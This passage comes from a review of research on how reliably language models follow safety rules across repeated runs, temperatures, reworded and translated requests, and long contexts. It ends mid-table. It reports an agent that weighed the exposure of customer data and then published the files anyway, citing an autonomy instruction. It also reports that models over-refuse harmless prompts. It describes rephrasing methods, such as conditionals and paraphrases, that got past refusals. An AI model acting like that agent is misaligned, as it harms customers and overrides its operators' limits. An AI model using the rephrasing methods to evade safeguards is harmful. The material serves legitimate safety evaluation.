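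The study's main limitation is that all four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The labels are also uncertain, since the two judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the two models whose answers both judges labelled, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers the judges agreed on.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

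Larsen's models flipped even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. A likely cause is the rounding effect described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that the variation comes from changes in the batch of requests, since the software can give exactly the same scores every time for a given batch. To the user, the traffic on the server therefore acts as a hidden random input. A common earlier explanation was that chips do many additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish, but the lab's 2025 work found that this rarely happens when a language model runs. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lab as saying that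 servers built on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

These rounding differences change the text much more often than the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and its label flipped on 5.1%. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical answers to 17.6%, and its label flipped on 9.2%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested models on encoded requests and found that 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from run to run, while 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped, with nearly as many flips in one direction as in the other.

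*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching affects refusals. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. About 0.16% of safety verdicts changed, after correction for scoring errors. An automated scorer had first put the rate at 0.51%, against 0.14% for ordinary knowledge questions, which made refusals look especially fragile. Kadadekar then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged only 17 to be real changes. Many of the rest were refusals in different words.

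A larger test with 15 models found no sign that safety verdicts flip more than others. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the models whose wording changed most between batch conditions also had the most flips. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect prompts from the small models. The verdict changed on 22 of them with standard software and on none with software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic causes the flips, though one person did all the manual checking.

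Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature zero are compatible with Kadadekar's 0.16%, because Larsen counted a flip if any of five answers differed, used three labels, included many borderline copyright requests and left the judge's mistakes in.

Even small differences between runs can reverse a comparison between similar models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same safety test twice with greedy decoding on four versions of a model, with one answer to each of 200 prompts. A version trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO gave fewer unsafe answers than the baseline in one run and more in the other. Grading the saved answers five more times did not reveal the problem, because the variation came from the model's answers, not the judge. The researchers switched to eight answers per prompt for their main results.

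The arithmetic fix can slow a server down, and testers who rent access to a model can't install it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead tries training the model to be less sensitive to rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts token probabilities when the temperature is above zero. Ordinary sampling usually causes much more variation than this shift does.

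### What a low temperature does to a verdict

Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable, which is easy to mistake for making the model safer. Suppose a single token decides the verdict and the model has only two options, one leading to a refusal and the other to a violation. If the violating token has probability q at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

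For three hypothetical requests, this gives the following violation probabilities:

| Request | Temp. 1 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 0.25 | Temp. 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Y | 40% | 30.8% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Z | 60% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Average | 36.7% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At temperature 0, each request gets the same verdict on every run, but the average violation rate is almost the same as at temperature 1. Request Z fails every time. Requests X and Y look safe, although at temperature 1 users would get a violation in one out of ten answers to X and four out of ten answers to Y.

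Lowering the temperature can even turn a request the model usually refuses into one it never refuses, because the probability of refusing may be split among several openings. Suppose three refusing openings have a probability of 20% each and a single complying opening has 40%. At temperature 1, the model refuses 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here begins the complying answer, so the model violates the rule in every run.

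*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) includes a case where greedy decoding made a model appear to retain more of its refusal behaviour than sampling did. The paper studies models that normally pass text through the same layers several times, and finds that they stop refusing when the number of passes is cut. It measures this with a gap between refusal rates, which falls towards zero as refusal behaviour disappears. For one small model limited to a single pass, the gap was 0.133 with greedy decoding. With sampling, it averaged 0.029 across three seeds, one of which gave a negative value.

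*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tries to keep greedy refusals while sampling everything else at a high temperature. The software starts each answer greedily and compares the opening tokens with a list of known refusals. If they keep matching, it returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the greedy start and samples an answer. This would help with requests X and Y, which the model refuses under greedy decoding, but not with request Z, where the greedy answer is already a violation.

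Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses. In the experiment, lower temperatures made the verdict steadier but did not reduce violations, since the rate of full answers was lowest at temperature 1.0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), by contrast, argues against deterministic inference altogether. Repeatable runs are still useful for tracing a fault, but to estimate how often users will see a violation, a tester should sample at the temperature those users will get.

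### Agents that repeat a whole task

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest repeated test of agents, covering 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

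Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The scoring may also be part of the reason, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent.

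The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost, and the latest ones did modestly better. Rewording caused more problems than technical faults, such as a tool returning an error or a database changing its date format, which most models handled well. The measure probably understates the problem because it divides average accuracy on the paraphrases by average accuracy on the originals. A model that fails ten tasks it had passed before the rewording, and passes ten it had failed, gets a perfect score.

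Task success is only loosely related to following rules, so the airline results on constraint violations matter more here. A judge model read each full transcript and checked whether the agent followed four rules: verify the customer's identity, make no unauthorized changes, charge or refund the right amount, and keep to the policy even if the customer argues against it. The newest models broke these rules much less often than the older ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for all the models, and severe violations were rare.

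So violations fell while outcome consistency hardly improved. An agent that succeeds in one run and fails in the next may well have followed the operator's rules both times. A low consistency score is therefore not evidence that the agent follows safety rules just as inconsistently.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose less than accuracy. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that reliability will improve on its own. They reply that no current model is close to always succeeding.

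The study used one software setup per benchmark, and others might give different results. The comparison between models is also uneven, because those that accepted a temperature of zero varied only through effects such as rounding and server load, while the reasoning models ran at their default settings with ordinary sampling. Rabanser and colleagues warn that using temperature zero may overestimate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

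### Models whose temperature users cannot set

Temperature zero is becoming less available. Anthropic stopped allowing non-default temperatures with Claude Opus 4.7, and it tells developers that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. An error message posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, describes a setting for how much the model reasons. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. To measure how consistent these models are, a tester has to repeat the prompt and count how often each result occurs.

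*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as coding agents in up to five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task. The researchers ran each of 212 tasks four times from a fresh start. Each task contained a trap, such as a software package that secretly sends out passwords when the agent installs it. A program checked files and server logs for the harm, so a judge model's mistakes could not be confused with variation in the agents' behavior. To avoid rewarding incompetence, the researchers counted a task only if the agent had completed a harmless version of it in all four attempts.

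The table shows how often the four runs of the same task in the same harness agreed, for five of the models:

| Model | Average harm rate | Harm in no run | Harm in 1 to 3 runs | Harm in all 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 74.6% | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.6% | 61.0% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 43.4% | 11.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 52.0% | 40.4% | 16.0% | 43.6% |
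| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 26.2% | 29.7% | 44.1% |

Verdicts varied on 12% to 30% of tasks, but most of the harm was repeatable. If Opus 4.8 had the same 19.1% chance of causing harm on every task, about 57% of tasks would show harm at least once in four runs, and only 0.1% would show it every time. In fact, 25.4% showed harm at least once and 13.4% showed it every time. These agents resemble the hypothetical Model B, which fails on particular prompts, more than Model A, which fails at random. Extra runs of the same tasks turned up fewer and fewer new failures. Across all models, the share of tasks with any harm rose from 46% with one run to 51% with two and 55% with four.

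A task with four clean runs may be unsafe, since the 95% upper bound on its violation probability is 53%. The designers also adjusted the tasks until a small model fell for most of the traps, so the harm rates are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The designers also decided what counted as harm, and the agent may never have seen those criteria as a written rule.

Each model's average barely changed between runs. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the 11 models, was 0.76 percentage points, close to the 0.74 expected from the mixed results if tasks vary independently. One run of a large benchmark can therefore give a repeatable average but little evidence of whether any particular task would have the same result again.

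Newer models were safer, and their behavior was less consistent on tasks where they still failed. On tasks where both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm at least once, Opus 4.6 did so in 95% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 77%, an improvement that would lower a consistency score.

A much smaller experiment, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), ran 26 coding prompts ten times each and recorded security verdicts. For Claude Opus 4.8, about 83% of runs matched the most common verdict for their prompt. But all ten runs had the same verdict on only 7 or 11 of the 26 prompts, depending on the setup.

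A model's written reasoning sometimes shows where two runs diverge. In one task, Feng and colleagues asked Kimi-K3 to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login and then publish the release. In one run, the model noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another run with the same prompt and harness, the model reasoned that the instruction was about finishing tasks, not bypassing safety judgment, and it stopped.

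It is hard to test from outside whether more reasoning makes such decisions more consistent or safer. When Feng and colleagues turned on Opus 4.8's reasoning in one harness, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23%. The temperature changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop.

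## Experiments that reword the request or the rule

A model that follows a rule on every repeat of one prompt may still break it when someone asks for the same thing in other words. Researchers test for this by changing the wording while trying to keep the meaning fixed. Most reword only the user's request. A tester might change "cancel my order and refund me" to "I want my money back for this order" and check whether the agent still looks up the order first. Others reword the rule instead, for example from "never issue a refund before looking up the order" to "look up the order before issuing any refund".

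Rewording the request tests how well a model applies its rule to the many ways people ask for things. Experiments can also reword the rule to measure how much the model's compliance rate depends on phrasing the operator may have chosen without much thought.

### Checking that a paraphrase is equivalent

Another language model usually writes the paraphrases, and it can change a request without anyone noticing. If the new wording asks for something different, the tested model may be right to respond differently, but the tester will count the change as inconsistency. A few bad paraphrases are enough to spoil a result. Suppose a model applies its rule perfectly, and 2% of paraphrases alter the request enough to change the correct verdict. With 25 paraphrases per request, and errors that fall independently, the share of requests with at least one changed verdict is

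1 − (1 − 0.02)^25 ≈ 40%

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) contains a possible example of models applying a rule inconsistently when a request is reworded. Its prompts asked for recommendations of local doctors, nursing homes and other services in several wordings. The tested models never refused a wording that asked for a list, but they refused wordings about advice or trust 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Asking for a list of doctors and asking which doctor to trust are arguably different requests, and a model with a rule against personal medical advice could treat them differently without being inconsistent.

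Researchers check in several ways that a paraphrase means the same as the original. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used software that converts each sentence into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match. They kept paraphrases that scored at least 0.60. This threshold is loose because two sentences on the same topic can reach it while asking for different things.

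Format rules allow a stricter check. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a checking model each new prompt and the code that would grade the answers. The model caught 898 of 900 prompts to which they had deliberately added errors.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) made the strictest check that rewording a rule had not changed its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, they reworded a safety policy, and three people compared each version with the original on six points: how strong the obligation was, what it covered, its exceptions, who had to prove what, the default verdict and the level of risk that counted as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

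A tester can also reduce the problem by judging the harm in an answer, not just whether the model refused. Usable instructions for a crime break the rule however the user asked for them. But if the paraphrase softened the request, the tester still can't conclude that the wording alone caused the violation.

### Rewriting 309 harmful requests

Most rewording experiments compare one verdict per wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a violation for each wording, using importance sampling, a method for rare events that a later section explains. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from a public collection called StrongREJECT and asked the model Grok-3 for 25 paraphrases of each. They did not ask it to find wordings that would get past a model's safety training. Grok-3 refused to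 paraphrase four requests about biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

The table gives three of their results, from two requests chosen at random. Both requests concerned prejudice against other people.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | about 200,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000014 | 0.0014 | 10,000 times |
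| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | about 2,250 times |

The smallest estimates are hard to confirm because the researchers sampled at most 10,000 answers per request, while the estimate for Llama with the original wording is about one violation in seven million answers. The highest estimates have more direct support. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

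These comparisons are between one original wording and the worst of 25 alternatives. Even if the original were typical, the worst of 25 others would usually have a higher violation probability. The experiment therefore shows how widely the probability varies between wordings, but it is not evidence that rewording makes a model less safe on average.

Some of the variation may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the request. The researchers judged the paraphrases generally equivalent but did not test each one. In one of their examples, a user wants help with a credit-card dispute and admits that it would trick the shop. The paraphrase leaves out this admission and asks how to proceed legally.

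Most of these shifts would not show up under greedy decoding, because it will usually return a refusal whether the violation probability is one in ten million or one in a thousand. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of the original requests. Drawing one random sample is hardly better. For the Llama rewrite in the table, one sample would fail to show a violation 99.86% of the time, and even 100 samples would fail to show one 87% of the time.

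Comparing verdicts between wordings doesn't help much either. Suppose two wordings have violation probabilities p₁ and p₂. One answer to each will disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). But two answers to the same wording can also disagree, with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the average of that figure for the two wordings leaves the disagreement due to rewording:

(p₁ − p₂)²

For the Phi-4 request this is 3.6%, which a large test could detect. For the Llama request it is about two in a million, even though the violation probability rose 10,000-fold.

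### Commands, questions and conditionals

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) varied the grammatical form of harmful requests. They started with 100 requests phrased as commands and had a Llama model rewrite each in seven other forms, including a statement, a past-tense question, a passive question and a conditional. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 16 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and counted a prompt as a successful attack if at least one answer was harmful.

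The conditional was the worst form for every model, raising the share of successful prompts by 15 percentage points for the most robust model, Tulu-3 70B, and by 71 points for the least robust, Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the gap between commands and the conditional was bigger in the larger model in three of the eight model families.

Ten attempts magnify the differences, because a prompt that produces a violation only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as a success. Sampling ten times also reveals problems that greedy decoding misses. For the small model Gemma-2 2B, the gap between commands and the worst form was 24 points with greedy decoding and 60 with ten samples.

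The researchers spot-checked the rewrites by hand, mainly for grammar. A question in the past tense can read like a question about history, so some forms may have made the user's intent less clear. However, the judge counted an answer as a success only if it was both compliant and harmful. When the researchers labelled 120 answers themselves, they agreed with the judge on 91.7%, and in nine of the ten disagreements the judge had recorded a refusal where they saw compliance. The success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

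Klerings and colleagues also found evidence that the models had partly learned to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. A simple classifier could detect harmful intent from the models' internal activity about equally well for all eight forms. In Gemma-2 2B, they located an internal feature associated with commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse all the harmful requests it had previously answered when they were phrased in another form, while amplifying random features made it refuse only 18% of them. In three public collections of training data, 59% to 87% of the prompts ended in a command.

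They then trained two versions of a Llama model, one with safety examples phrased only as commands and one with the examples in mixed forms. The success rate for conditionals was 85% in the first version and 8% in the second. For commands it rose from zero to 23%, possibly because the mixed version had seen fewer safety examples phrased as commands. The worst-case rate therefore fell from 85% to 23%, since commands were the worst form for the second version. The paper's introduction says it fell to 8%, which is the second version's rate for conditionals.

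### Refusals in GPT-4-series models

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with requests that the models had already refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1. They included requests for ransom notes, malware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Each request had 25 variants. The model answered each variant once, and Heverin labelled the answers by hand.

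GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o, and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1, had at least one variant that the model answered partially or fully. If these failures had been spread randomly across the requests, about 67% and 74% of requests would have had at least one. They were concentrated in fewer requests, which averaged roughly four failures each.

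What the user asked for mattered more than how they asked:

| Requested item | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of variants that got a partial or full answer. The type of rewording had only a weak effect on the outcome.

These results probably overstate the effect of wording. Some variants asked for a high-level or conceptual description, which is a different request and may deserve a different answer. Heverin also reports no repeated runs of the original wording, so some of the failures might have happened without any rewording. The sample included only requests that the model had initially refused, so random variation could produce new violations but not new refusals.

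The effect of rewording can depend on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a claim of legal authority before each request and then paraphrased the claim. When the claim was to be a lawyer, Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording and 12 with the other. For Apertus, the paraphrase raised refusals from 34 to 57.

### Translated requests

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *PowerBench* (2026) recounts that in 2023, GPT-4 answered unsafe requests it had refused in English after researchers translated them into languages with little training text. Newer models can be much more consistent. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of 190 requests separately, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in each of the nine language combinations.

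The language of a harmless prompt can also change how often a model refuses it. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. A tester who treats every refusal as good behavior would conclude that GPT-5.2 was safer in English.

A model may also avoid giving a harmful answer because it did not understand the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers that a judge had marked as not harmful. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals, and 79.2% were deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. Such a model has a low violation rate in those languages, but the rate could rise if a later version understands them better.

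### Rewording the rule

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury kept the texts the same and worded the instructions in four ways. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. The instructions told the models to return only a JSON object (a structured format that other programs can read) with the category and some supporting phrases. The researchers ran each version of the instructions three times.

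The choice of category hardly depended on the wording for most of the models, but the format sometimes did. The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON from the answers of three models:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

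Qwen chose the same category as it did under the original instructions 94% to 95% of the time, even with the paraphrases that ruined its formatting. Random variation can't explain the formatting failures, because Qwen produced extractable JSON in all three runs of the original instructions for 98.4% of the news items.

Changes in meaning might explain part of the difference in results between wordings. The original instructions and paraphrase 2 say that the supporting phrases must be a "list". Paraphrases 1 and 3, the two on which Qwen failed, ask for three phrases without using that word. In the researchers' example of a failure, Qwen wrote three phrases in a row without the brackets that make them a list. This still broke the instruction to return JSON, but Qwen had less guidance on how to follow that instruction. The missing word can't explain Llama's results, since Llama failed on paraphrase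 2 and did well on paraphrase 3.

The instructions also banned any text outside the JSON. Mistral, which looks consistent in the table, obeyed this rule in only about 15% of answers under every wording. With the original instructions, six of the eight models scored between 12.9% and 15.2% on it. Such similar scores across models suggest that something in the test setup contributed.

Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy that judge models apply to records of agents' actions. They also reran each judge on the unchanged policy and subtracted the disagreement between those reruns. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points each kind of rewording added:

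| Judge model | Disagreement between reruns | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts with each rewrite, but most of those verdicts would have changed even with the same wording. Without the reruns, the model would have looked highly sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6-Sol, the only leading model in the test, showed no added disagreement.

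A judge that ignored the policy would also pass this test, so the researchers replaced the strict policy with a lenient one as a control. This changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues' figures show a much larger response to this real change than to cosmetic ones, although the paper describes the two responses as comparable in strength. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) proposes stronger controls: deleting the rule, replacing it with one from another field, or reversing its "must" and "must not". If deleting the rule leaves a verdict unchanged, the model was not applying the rule.

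Sensitivity to rewording also depends on the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was least affected by rewording the main policy but most affected by rewording a second one. A model that passes this test with one operator's rules may therefore fail it with another's.

### Four ways to summarise the results

A tester can summarise results from several wordings in at least four ways, which can rank the same models differently. Suppose two models are each tested on four requests, each in five wordings. Model D has a 4% chance of breaking the rule on each of the 20 prompts. Model E has a 60% chance of breaking it on one wording of one request and never breaks it on the other 19 prompts.

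| Summary | Model D | Model E | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | 4% | 3% | E |
| Spread (highest minus lowest wording, averaged over requests) | 0 points | 15 points | D |
| Expected share of requests with any flip, with one answer per wording | 18.5% | 15% | E |
| Worst wording | 4% | 60% | D |

The mean predicts violations in ordinary use only if the tester weights each wording by how often real users choose it, and 25 paraphrases from Grok-3 are not a sample of what users type. If users can rephrase until they get what they want, the worst wording matters more than the mean. An auditor can use the spread to judge whether testing a single wording would have been enough, but a model that always breaks the rule gets a perfect score on spread, as it does on outcome consistency. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out, as in the paraphrase test by Rabanser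 and colleagues.

The share of requests with any flip rises with the number of wordings, just as it does with the number of runs. Model D would score 18.5% with five wordings and 64% with 25. It would get the same scores if the tester repeated one wording five or 25 times, so the measure can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

Dong and colleagues use a strict version of this measure, which counts a test case as passed only if the model succeeds on all ten related prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts and about 78% of the test cases on the strict measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. This drop is not evidence that wording affected GPT-5, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Some of the ten prompts also changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The 46 models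 still ranked differently on the two measures, with Gemma-3-27B 17th on the original prompts and 7th on the strict measure.

A cut-off can exaggerate differences between models too. Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. They then scored how strongly each refusal contradicted the model's acceptance of similar prompts, and counted scores of at least 0.75 as severe. 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The average scores were much closer, at 0.737 for Mistral, just below the cut-off, and 0.670 for Qwen.

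The worst wording is the hardest of the four to estimate, because the tester picks the highest of many noisy numbers. If a tester samples ten answers to each of Model D's 20 prompts, there is about a 70% chance that at least one prompt will show a violation rate of 20% or more, even if the true rate is 4% for every prompt. Testers can avoid this by choosing the worst wording from one set of answers and measuring it on a new set, as Angell and colleagues did for 100 of their requests.

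## Experiments with longer contexts and conversations

Most of the experiments so far used short prompts, with the rule and the request close together. In ordinary use, a rule may come at the start of a context that then fills with documents, tool results and dozens of messages. A model that follows the rule at first may break it later.

A long conversation differs from a short one in at least three ways. It contains more text, it has more turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and its earlier turns contain things the model may copy or obey. Comparing turn 1 with turn 50 changes all three at once, so each needs its own control:

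| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Added length | The same request with and without unrelated filler text |
| Number of turns | The same amount of text in one message or spread over many |
| Content of earlier turns | The same number of turns and a similar length, but different things said |

### Harmful tasks buried in filler

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested how context length affects four models working as agents. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. They chose the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles on a related topic or descriptions of other tasks.

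With random padding placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts its final rate at about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the original rate, or about 40%, so the size of the drop is unclear. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until the padding approached its maximum context length, when its refusal rate jumped.

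Padding seems to have made both models less capable, so the changes in how often they refused harmful tasks are not good evidence that GPT-4.1-nano became safer or Grok more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok's fell to zero. Both models also got much worse at completing the harmful tasks, so although Grok refused less at 200,000 tokens, it could do almost nothing that an attacker would want.

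A model follows a rule against harmful tasks only if it refuses them because they are harmful. A model that has lost track of its task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and the judge will record a refusal. But the model would give the same reply to a harmless task, and it might do the harmful one if the user removed the padding. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. When they extended GPT-4.1-nano's padding to 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate dropped again while its ability to do the tasks kept falling.

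A tester can detect this problem by measuring how often the model refuses harmless tasks at every length. Suppose padding raises a model's refusal rate from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 35% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates is five percentage points at both lengths, so the model is no better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones.

In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent used at least one tool before refusing, and for Grok this share grew as the padding got longer. An agent that gathers the material for a fraud may already have broken the rule, even if it then declines to send the email.

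*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by 14% to 85%, although the models could still retrieve all the information they needed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that accuracy fell even when the added text was only whitespace.

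*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) extends refusal tests to 15 leading models and contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The model reads a long text with the pieces of a harmful request scattered through it, then gets a neutral question that it can answer only by putting the pieces together. Comparing the results with those for openly stated requests separates the effect of length from the difficulty of noticing the harm. The safety score counts every answer that fails to achieve the harmful goal as safe, so a model that can't assemble the pieces scores as well as one that assembles them and refuses. The score therefore needs the same check against harmless tasks.

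### Separating length from turns

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) varied context length and the number of turns separately. Twelve models worked through a scripted session to find a fault in a website. On turn 2, they read a policy with eight formatting rules, three on what to include and five on what to avoid. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

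One group of sessions had no added text. Another had descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points, with 30 runs behind each figure:

| Turn of the report | No added text | About 10,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% |
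| 20 | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% |

The same reports always included the required incident number. Across the whole dataset, Gamage found that the amount of text predicted violations, but not the number of turns. The Mistral figures don't fit this finding well. The extra text may have lowered compliance at turn 5, but from turn 10 on it made no consistent difference, while compliance kept falling in both groups. Compliance may have fallen because the model was copying its own earlier bullet points, which Gamage acknowledges the experiment cannot rule out.

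For two other models, Gamage added a third group with filler of similar length about neutral monitoring tools. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filler caused 38% as many extra violations as the cloud tools did, and in Llama 3.3 70B it caused none. So the subject of the added text mattered as well as its length.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay in long contexts while requirements persist, which would be worrying because many security rules are prohibitions. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the bullet-point rule and, in Mistral, a ban on code blocks. Mistral followed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of runs at every depth. Qwen 3.5 broke a requirement (to end each reply with an audit tag) in more than half of its runs at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke the rules only twice in 363 runs. Gamage also did not test any security rules, such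 as a ban on revealing passwords.

### Fifty-turn conversations

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep following a user's instructions over longer conversations. They collected 1,446 constraints from real chatbot conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The user asks a new question in every turn, and the answer passes if it satisfies all the constraints in force. They tested eleven models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best overall.

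The table shows how far accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50. The paper reports these drops as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

| Constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
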